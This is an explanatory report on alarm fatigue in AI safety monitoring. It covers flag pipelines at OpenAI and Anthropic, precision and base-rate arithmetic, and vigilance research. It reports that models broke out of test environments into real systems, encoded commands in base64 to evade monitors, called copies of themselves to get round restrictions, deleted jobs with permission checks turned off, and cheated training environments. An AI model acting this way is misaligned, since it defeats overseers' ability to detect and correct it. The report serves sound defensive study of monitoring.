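# Alarm fatigue and missed warnings in AI safety monitoring

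## How safety flags are raised and reviewed at AI companies

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or weakly to alarms after many have needed no action. The term comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound so often for harmless reasons that a nurse may respond late to an alarm that matters. AI companies now face a similar problem. They run automated monitors over safety tests, AI agents working inside the company, and conversations with users. A single monitor can produce thousands of warnings a week, and people must decide which ones are real.

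AI companies' own publications document several cases in which a correct warning led to no action. It is much harder to establish that overload caused the failure, because a company can also miss a real problem when the evidence is ambiguous or when nobody is assigned to look for it.

A flag is a record, made by an automated monitor or a person, that something may need review. An alarm is a flag that interrupts a person and calls for a timely response. Most flags at AI companies are not alarms. Triage means sorting flags by urgency and deciding which to investigate, escalate or close.

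### From monitor to action

Suppose a coding agent cannot reach a file it needs, so it uses a login credential that its user never meant it to have. The session's transcript records everything the model read, wrote and did. A monitor, usually another language model with instructions about what to look for, reads the transcript and scores it. If the score passes a set threshold, the monitor raises a flag.

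Most flags turn out to be harmless, so a filter (often a second model) removes the familiar kinds of false positive. The rest wait in a queue until a reviewer reads a summary or the transcript, then either closes the flag or escalates it to someone with the authority to act. That person might undo what the agent did, search for similar sessions, tighten the monitor or change how the company trains the next model.

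### Four sources of flags

Evaluations, the tests a company runs on a model before and after release, leave transcripts that monitors can scan. Until the summer of 2026, much of this scanning happened late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts from cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. A wider scan then covered roughly 481 million transcripts,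 of which the first stage passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. The company found no further case as severe.

Misuse classifiers score users' messages and the model's replies for prohibited content, such as help with biological weapons or malware, and can block a reply as well as log a flag. These flags concern the user's conduct more than the model's, so the final decision may be whether to ban the user or refer them to the police.

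Some newer monitors watch the agents that companies use for their own coding and research. Because these agents have broad access to internal systems, METR, an independent evaluator, made them the subject of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Finally, people send in reports. Anthropic's employees use a thumbs-down button and internal Slack channels, and they are especially inclined to report odd behavior in the first days of a new model. For outsiders, Anthropic lists bug bounty programs, an email address for safety issues and a disclosure form for security flaws. A person's judgment, rather than a threshold, prompts each incident report.

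### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described the monitor it used for its internal coding agents. The monitor covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's commands to other software and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Other monitors, some built on older models, checked the same sessions, which gives some protection if a model is lenient toward copies of itself.

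Each alert has a severity level, which determines how quickly it is reviewed. The more serious ones go to a human reviewer at the company within 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of sessions, OpenAI counted about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one per ten thousand sessions. Many of those came from people deliberately provoking the behavior as a test.

Staged tests complicate the count of flags because a monitor is right to flag a staged attack, but the reviewer finds nothing to fix. Among the unstaged cases, OpenAI found agents that encoded commands in base64 (a way of rewriting text as an unreadable string) to get around monitors, and others that called copies of themselves to bypass restrictions. Some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had seen no sabotage and no scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.

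Even a full transcript can leave a reviewer unsure what happened. In one session, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually began replying with instructions to delete security keys, worded as orders that an AI on the other end might obey. OpenAI leaned toward explaining this as extreme confusion. A reader could just as easily conclude that the agent was trying to make the questions stop, although it is hard to see how deleting keys would have done that. Two careful reviewers could put this flag in different categories and give it different severities.

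OpenAI said the monitor had caught everything employees reported independently, plus more, and offered this as evidence that it misses little. That standard is fairly easy to meet, because employees report only what they happen to notice, and the comparison leaves out any behavior that both the staff and the monitor missed. OpenAI described testing the monitor against agents trained to hide their reasoning, and against attacks more generally, as a high priority for future work.

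OpenAI also offers monitoring to customers who build agents on its models, and the customer's own team triages the flags. *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for that service, states that a flag calls for review of the agent's actions but does not establish that anyone broke a rule. The first notice contains only an identification number. When the customer looks it up, the stated reason may be a broad category or blank. Review runs alongside the agent's work, so the flagged action may already be complete, and stopping the conversation does not reverse it.

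### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic has published more about how it reduces the number of flags before a person reviews them. According to its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026 a monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent made for more than 90% of employees. The monitor raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A smaller model removed common false positives, and another tool summarized the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or about one for every 500 flags.

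By April the arrangement had grown. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, describes two monitors. One checks only what the model wrote. The other also checks the prompt, and samples a quarter of the consequential actions by the most common internal agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything. Because sessions are long, this sampling covers most of the prompts from common agents at some point. A second stage discards 95% of the second monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week across the whole pipeline. They were still reading about 50 a week in August, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At the end of August Anthropic reported that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

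OpenAI's monitor covers nearly everything and sends urgent cases to a person within half an hour. Anthropic reviews a sample of finished work and limits how much its reviewers examine each week, while separate controls do some of the blocking. Neither company has published the share of real problems it catches in ordinary traffic, so the available figures don't show which approach catches more.

Anthropic ran one test of the stage that discards transcripts. Staff added five transcripts from an internal attack exercise to a day's traffic, and four of them were surfaced. The sample is tiny, and Anthropic says it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on detection.

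When a reviewer finds something strange, it goes onto the company's internal Slack, where staff consider how much effort it deserves. They are more likely to assemble a proper team for a major problem and less likely to pursue a failure that is rare and has no clear path to a serious incident. This is a sensible way to spend scarce time, but it puts the first sign of an unfamiliar problem at a disadvantage, because that sign will usually be rare and hard to connect to any harm. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these follow-up investigations work.

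### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four measures describe how well a monitor distinguishes real problems from harmless activity. The counts below are invented, but in them the monitor flags about 1% of harmless sessions, which is close to the rate at which Anthropic's April monitors flagged internal traffic.

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag raised | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 |
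| No flag | 2 | 98,980 | 98,982 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all monitored items that are real problems, here 20 of 100,000, or 0.02%. Recall is the share of real problems that are flagged, 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged, 1,000 of 99,980, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, 18 of 1,018, or about 1.8%.

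A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is good by most standards, but it produces mostly false alarms when harmful sessions are rare. If 20 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, the monitor flags about 18 of them, along with about 1,000 of the 99,980 harmless ones. Its reviewer therefore opens about 56 harmless flags for each real one.

A filter shortens the reviewer's queue but also discards some real problems. Suppose one discards 95% of these flags and keeps four in five of the real problems, as in Anthropic's small test. The queue falls from 1,018 flags to about 51, of which about 14, or more than a quarter, are real. But six of the original 20 problems never reach the reviewer, because the monitor missed two and the filter discarded four.

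### Where a real problem gets lost

A real problem can go unaddressed in four ways: the monitor never flags it, nobody reads the flag, a reviewer misjudges the flag, or a reviewer judges it correctly but nobody acts in time. The last three are triage failures, since the warning existed. Alarm fatigue can explain an unread or misjudged flag, but not a monitor's failure to raise one. When a correct judgment leads to no action, the problem lies with authority, resources or priorities.

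In some of the largest recorded gaps, no flag was raised. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for biological misuse did not run on traffic from its human-feedback vendors between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access without these classifiers. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so reviewers had nothing to review. ai.rud.is reports that when Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

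Outsiders often cannot tell whether a warning sign was never recorded or was recorded and overlooked. After the cybersecurity incidents, Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter from Congress asking whether anyone at Anthropic or the security company Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The logs may never have been collected, or they may have plainly shown the odd traffic without anyone reading them.

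Anthropic has reported cases of AI systems accidentally deleting computing jobs, both with and without monitoring. In a case from its August report, an employee's agent launched further agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster. None of these agents was monitored, and staff learned of them from the damage. In two incidents that Anthropic described in April, the monitor did flag Mythos Preview as it mass-deleted jobs by mistake. The flags never reached a researcher, probably because the second stage gave priority to more catastrophic kinds of risk. This hardly counts as alarm fatigue, because software set the warnings aside before anyone saw them. The volume of flags explains why the filter exists, but the published facts establish no further link to alarm fatigue.

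Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives when checking its training environments, the automatically scored tasks on which its models practice. Some environments had flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. Monitors flagged these environments and a person had to rule on each flag, and by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. The mistaken dismissals left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Alarm fatigue would be expected in these conditions, but Anthropic did not report how many flags each reviewer handled or whether accuracy fell as the load rose. Its stated remedy, stricter criteria for dismissing a flag, would make equal sense if the problem were unclear rules.

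When Anthropic's coding agent tries to run a command outside a preapproved list, the software usually pauses for the user's approval, which makes this an alarm in the strict sense. Anthropic judged these checks weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It said the likely reason was that the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious, so users exercise little caution. This is an informed guess, since Anthropic could observe the behavior but published no measurements.

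The last kind of loss also occurred in the training environments. Cheating and misconfigurations began to appear faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them, so a correct ruling did not guarantee a prompt repair. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after they were repaired.

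### How this differs from watching a bedside monitor

Much of the best evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals, where a bedside alarm sounds while the patient is in trouble and a nurse can walk over and look. Most AI flags instead concern something that has already happened, and they wait in a queue, sometimes for days. One exception is a classifier that Anthropic has run on its high-risk evaluations since the summer of 2026, which blocks an attempted escape from the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person immediately.

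Flagged transcripts also take longer to check than hospital alarms. A nurse can often tell in seconds that a sensor has slipped off a finger, while a reviewer needs minutes to read even a modest transcript. The runs behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The reviewer may also never learn whether a decision was right, because an agent's reasons are harder to check than a patient's pulse. In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Weeks later, after rerunning the sessions with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the reasoning had been biased toward carrying on with the task. If specialists can change their minds about three heavily studied cases, a reviewer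 with 50 transcripts a week will close some flags without ever finding out whether that was correct. This makes precision and recall hard to measure on real traffic and deprives reviewers of feedback that could help them improve.

Unlike a patient's heart, an AI model can learn where an alarm's threshold sits, and it can produce text that misleads the person or program checking it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the earlier incidents, they missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's insistence that its surroundings were simulated led the monitors to classify it as causing no real harm. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring found a strategy that got past it almost every time. Training can make this worse, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping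 the behavior. To avoid creating this incentive, Anthropic modified the version of its escape classifier that runs during training.

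## Why people start to miss real alarms

Psychologists began studying missed warnings during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers were hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. The observers were well trained and motivated, but the longer they stayed on watch, the more often they missed the blip that marked a submarine. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. His experiments began a line of research that now covers airport screeners, radiologists and people who work alongside automatic alarms. People miss real alarms for several separate reasons, which call for different remedies.

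### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, recounts that in sessions of up to two hours, detections dropped drastically after the first half hour and stayed low. A National Academies chapter, *Vigilance and Target Detection*, puts the drop at only about 10% over the first 30 minutes, followed by a more gradual decline. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss typically came within the first 15 minutes.

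A half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone call encouraging people to try harder also improved it sharply, though probably more by interrupting the task than by encouraging them. A briefing that told them when to be on high alert had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, adds that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline in performance.

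### Sensitivity and criterion

A watcher's detection rate may fall because they have become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, or because they can tell the two apart as well as ever but now want stronger evidence before reporting a skip. Vigilance researchers adopted signal detection theory in the early 1960s to separate these possibilities.

Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives a plain account of the theory. Every item leaves the observer with evidence of some strength. Real problems tend to produce stronger evidence than harmless items, but the two ranges overlap, like two bell curves whose tails cross. The observer settles on a point along the scale, the criterion, and reports whatever lies above it. A strict criterion produces few false alarms and many misses, while a lenient one does the reverse. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves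 in standard deviations. A researcher can calculate it from two percentages:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

An observer's hit rate and false-alarm rate correspond to a monitor's recall and false-positive rate. The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,020 flags, of which 20 are real. On a good day, the reviewer escalates 84% of the real flags and 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2. A few months later, the reviewer escalates only half of the real ones. The invented figures below show two ways this could have happened.

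| Reviewer | Real flags escalated, of 20 | Harmless flags escalated, of 1,000 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a good day | 17 | 160 | 2 |
| With a stricter criterion | 10 | 23 | 2 |
| With lower sensitivity | 10 | 160 | 1 |

The reviewer with the stricter criterion can still tell real flags from harmless ones, so the team has to change what the reviewer is willing to escalate, perhaps by explaining how harmful a miss would be or by showing that more flags are real than the reviewer assumes. After returning to the old criterion, this reviewer again catches 17 real flags and escalates 160 harmless ones. The reviewer with lower sensitivity can also catch 17 by becoming more lenient, but would then escalate 500 harmless flags. That reviewer needs help telling the two kinds of flag apart, such as rest, more time per flag or a better summary.

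A manager could easily overlook the stricter criterion. About 30% of that reviewer's escalations are real, compared with 10% on a good day, and the people who receive them will probably be pleased.

### What declines over a watch

Psychologists disagree about whether people miss more signals during a long watch because their sensitivity falls or because their criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory blamed a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a different version of the clock test, found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s most of the evidence favored the criterion: people became steadily stricter as a watch went on, and where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. Raja Parasuraman argued that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and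 the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Then in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them.

Thomson and colleagues later objected that many of these losses in sensitivity could be an artifact. Modern vigilance tasks are often so easy that people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. If people then become stricter about what they report, false alarms can barely fall, so only hits visibly drop, and the formula counts this as lost sensitivity. To test this, the researchers had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals and included some animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to the real targets with responses to these lures alone, they found that people had become stricter over time but were no worse at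 telling the two apart.

Another group disputed both the argument and the methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's paper ignored much of the earlier literature. They also describe a third possibility, that the person stops paying attention for parts of a watch. Such lapses lower both hits and false alarms, so they can be mistaken for a change in criterion or sensitivity. When researchers reanalyzed one large dataset with a method that allowed for lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses of sensitivity are artifacts, but that it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

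The underlying cause is also unsettled. According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the predominant theory is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources, and a rival theory is that the mind wanders. A reviewer needs rest if the first theory is right, but a more engaging task might work as well as rest if the second is.

The firmest finding for a monitoring team is that people usually demand stronger evidence as a watch goes on. They also seem to become worse at judging that evidence on some tasks but not others.

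### When real problems are rare

Mackworth's skip was over in a moment, so a volunteer who looked away missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such vigilance experiments with screening work, where an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. But even when people can look for as long as they like, their miss rates climb steeply as targets become rare. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues found this in 2005, and researchers now call it the low-prevalence effect. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when these appear in a tenth of the images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Targets are even rarer in cancer screening and airport checks, where they appear well below 1% of the time, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence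 effect*.

An early objection was that people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row start pressing the button too quickly, and that they catch many of their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reproduces the abstract of an experiment that tested this by putting a target in 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search. People raised more false alarms, as they would if their criterion had shifted toward "yes", but they did not give their repeated "yes" answers any faster. Haste from repetition is therefore a poor explanation for the change.

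*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) gives strong evidence that working radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. The researchers slipped 100 existing mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that a case was out of place. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary practice and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

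The two settings differed in stakes as well as in the number of cancers, since no patient's care depended on the test session. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that this should have made the radiologists less motivated during the test, but people who know they are in a study may also concentrate harder.

A stricter criterion may not explain the whole gap either. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the test session, a difference that could be chance. By the formula above, if the radiologists had kept the sensitivity of the test session and only become strict enough to lower false positives to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, well below the 30% they missed in the clinic. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 50 cancers and pools the answers of 14 people, but it suggests that the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

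Eye-tracking studies provide similar evidence. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. Mind wandering may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) examined how often the minds of 60 people wandered as they searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets.

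Newly trained airport screeners are also worse at spotting weapons when weapons are rare. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at spotting them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when weapons were scarce again.

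Wolfe's group tested seven ways to help people find rare targets in the laboratory, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of common targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people detect more of the rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms, so they probably made people more willing to report a target without making them better at telling whether one was present. Most later attempts have worked little better, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn.

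The rarity of each type of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers behave the same way, someone who often sees models cheat on coding tests could stay alert to cheating but overlook a model's first attempt to copy itself to an outside server.

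### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

An alarm points to a possible problem, so the person only has to decide whether to respond, whereas a radiologist has to find a tumor unaided. People who hear an alarm may still do nothing because the last several were false, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effects of false alarms using the threat of electric shock. Participants received three successive warnings, A, B and C, and had three minutes to protect themselves before the shock. Most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began. Breznitz then changed the procedure to try to separate the effect of false alarms on people's fear from the effect on their protective behavior. The distinction matters for a monitoring team because a reviewer who no longer feels any urgency may still open every flag, so the team would learn little about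 what reviewers do by asking only how worried they are.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If they thought 30% were true, they responded to about 30%. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none.

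Matching works badly if the person cannot tell which alarms are true, even though it feels like a fair compromise. When 30% are true, answering a random 30% is right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Ignoring every alarm is right 70% of the time, and answering every alarm at least catches every real problem. With the queue in the table above, where about 2% of flags are real, a reviewer who matched at random would open one flag in 50 and find about one in 50 of the real problems. Real reviewers do better because they can choose which flags to open based on their contents.

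People who still answer alarms may answer them more slowly. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how the share of true warnings affected response time. Hospital researchers have since applied this approach to alarm fatigue, and later authors cite the experiment as evidence that repeated false alarms slow people down.

Something like matching may also explain part of Mackworth's decline. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies, which suggested that people begin a watch expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Gawron describes the vicious circle hypothesis, in which an observer who becomes stricter says "yes" less often, takes this as a sign that real signals are rare, and becomes stricter again. A flag reviewer who seldom learns whether a closed flag was real seems especially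 prone to this, because each real flag closed by mistake looks like another false alarm.

It is less clear how a team should set expectations in training. Gawron reports that newly trained operators' performance declines less over a watch if their training contained few signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better afterward, whether signals were then common or rare. These findings could both be right, because Gawron describes how much performance falls during a watch and the other studies describe how good it is overall.

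### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

False alarms can also affect what people do when no alarm is sounding. The researcher Joachim Meyer uses "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean holding back when there is none. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested whether the two are independent. In theory they should be, because the right level of compliance depends on how many alarms are true, while the right level of reliance depends on how often a real problem occurs when the alarm is silent.

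Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a drifting target with a joystick while watching a deliberately awkward gauge and pressing a key if it left its safe range. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. For a third group, the alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded falsely 32 times. For the fourth, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

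In the false-alarm group, 40 of 72 alarms were true, a far higher share than most AI monitors achieve. Even so, the students in this group monitored the gauge worse than those with no alarm. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while the unaided group took 0.91 seconds on the same trials and the group with a perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds. Their d′ for detecting failures was 2.04, against 3.03 for the unaided group. They were still listening to the alarms, since they agreed with 93% of the true ones. They seem to have checked the gauge each time before answering, but they still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

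The group whose alarm missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded, so the misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms, however, reduced both compliance and reliance. Students in the false-alarm group could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, because their alarm never missed a failure. But their joystick tracking was worse than the unaided group's even before any alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable, without distinguishing false alarms from misses.

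Each group had only about eight people, and the pattern differed in other experiments, where missed failures also made people somewhat less willing to act on alarms. So it is too early to say that false alarms are always the more damaging error.

Unlike these students, who could check a gauge at a glance, an AI company's reviewers cannot check tens of thousands of unflagged sessions. They depend on the monitor to flag any problems, whether or not they trust it. If the company uses a model for the first review, they also depend on that model to pass on the real alarms.

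### When ignoring alarms is rational

It can be sensible to ignore alarms that are mostly false. Evans and colleagues give the example "Was that a flying saucer? Probably not." If one flag in 51 is real and each takes 10 minutes to check, a reviewer spends eight and a half hours for every real problem. That is too long to spend finding an agent that deleted a temporary file, but well worth it to find one that is stealing credentials. A check is worthwhile when the chance that the flag is real, multiplied by the harm that checking would prevent, outweighs the time and effort the check takes. The same comparison can help set a monitor's threshold.

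This reasoning justifies ignoring a group of flags only if the flags are similar. Suppose that one noisy rule produces 1,000 of the 1,020 flags, including five real problems, and a second rule produces the other 20, including 15 real problems. Overall precision is still about 2%, but anyone who ignores the whole queue also ignores the second rule's flags, three-quarters of which are real problems.

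The reviewer's estimate also has to be current. A new model may misbehave more often than the last one, and a reviewer who has stopped opening flags will be slow to find out.

The person who saves the 10 minutes is also not always the one harmed. An employee with work to finish may reasonably approve an agent's command without reading it, even though the company would much rather they read it. This is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that users of its coding agent approve commands carelessly because nearly all the commands are harmless.

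Random matching is hard to defend on any of these grounds, because if one of several indistinguishable flags is worth opening, the others are too, at least until the reviewer runs out of time.

### From clocks and mammograms to transcripts

None of these experiments involved people reading transcripts of AI agents. Applying their results to that work is an inference, and it is stronger for some of the mechanisms than for others.

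The low-prevalence effect seems the most likely to carry over. A transcript, like a mammogram, stays on the screen, and the reader decides when to stop looking. If the transcript is long, the reader may stop too soon. The effect should be weaker after a good filter. If the filter raises the share of real flags from 2% to 25%, the reader has less reason to expect nothing, although an unusual kind of problem would still be rare.

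The cry-wolf effect and response matching apply best to approval prompts, because an employee sees many similar prompts and can dismiss each with a keystroke. A reviewer whose job is to read flags is less free to ignore them but may still skim them.

Mackworth's 30-minute figure for the decline may not hold for transcript reviewers, because they set their own pace and can go back over a passage. It is probably a better guide for staff who watch a live evaluation, where a brief sign of trouble can scroll past. Reviewers' minds can still wander when they read for hours, and Shalev observes that a spelling mistake is much easier to spot in one sentence than in a long text.

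A company could test the low-prevalence effect directly by adapting the mammogram study. It would put the same known cases into the ordinary queue and into a batch where half the transcripts are real problems, then compare the miss rates. Anthropic planted five attack transcripts in a day's traffic, but this tested the software that filters flags, so the result does not measure how often readers miss a real problem.

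## Working out how many flags a team can read

A reviewer with perfect judgment will still miss a real problem if the flag is waiting unread in the queue. A team can estimate before switching on a monitor how many flags will arrive, what share will point to real problems, and how long each will wait for review. The arithmetic is simple, although some of the inputs are guesses.

### Predicting how many flags will be real

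Suppose a monitor checks N sessions. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the monitor raises N × b × r flags on real problems and N × (1 − b) × f flags on harmless sessions. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which here converts the fraction of real problems that get flagged into the fraction of flags that are real problems. With the rates of the invented monitor described earlier (0.02%, 90% and 1%), the result is about 0.00018 / 0.01018, the same 1.8% as before.

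A team can predict workload more easily than precision, because it can measure a false-positive rate but usually has to guess how often its models misbehave. When real problems are rare, nearly every flag is false, so the total is close to N × f whatever the base rate is. The invented monitor raises 1,018 flags per 100,000 sessions. If real problems were ten times rarer, it would still raise about 1,000, but fewer than two would be real.

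Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied Bayes' rule to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. Each day, its computers logged a million records, and two attempted intrusions left traces in about 10 records each. If every 10 records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events were attempted intrusions.

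Suppose the detector catches both intrusions and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. It raises one false alarm and two true ones a day, so precision is about 66%. If recall drops to 70%, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and precision is about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits the usefulness of such a detector far more than recall does.

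The arithmetic is sound, but Axelsson also needed to know how many false alarms a person will put up with, and nobody had tested this in computer security. Axelsson assumed that the officer could cope if about half of the alarms were false, and argued from studies of power stations and paper mills that even this was probably too many. The officer might start ignoring alarms even with enough time to investigate them all. A team therefore has to check both the number of flags and the share that are real, because hiring more readers lets it read more flags but doesn't raise that share.

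The same rule can make a poor monitor look good. In the invented example, 98,980 of the 98,982 unflagged sessions, or 99.998%, are harmless. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.98%, so the high figure is not proof that the monitor misses almost nothing.

A team can raise precision by waiting for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that a company that acts on every signal pays heavily for false alarms, while one that ignores them gets no benefit from its detector. It proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. A second signal can help a lot. By Bayes' rule, if two monitors each have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 62% of the sessions that both flag are real problems. Recall falls to 81%, because each monitor misses some problems that the other catches.

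In practice, monitors' mistakes will often be related. If two monitors both read a model's explanation of its own behavior, a false explanation may cause both to miss the same problem, so the second adds much less than calculated.

### Measuring the false-positive rate first

A team can estimate the false-positive rate by running the monitor on saved transcripts without sending the flags to anyone. If the monitor flags 100 of 10,000 ordinary transcripts, the rate is about 1%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.8% to 1.2% because of sampling error. At 100,000 sessions a week, the team should expect about 800 to 1,200 flags.

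The saved transcripts have to resemble the traffic that the monitor will check, because a monitor that works in one setting can be useless in another. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for example, stop customers from using its models for hacking. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic tested them on the transcripts in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The model is instructed to attack something in these exercises, so the classifiers fire almost from the start. Anthropic does not run them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

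The false-flag rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. The Claude Mythos 5 transcript from those incidents contains 1,881 actions. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, a harmless session of that length has about an 85% chance of raising at least one flag (1 − 0.999¹⁸⁸¹, assuming errors on different actions are independent). A monitor that rarely flags short chats can therefore flag most long agent sessions.

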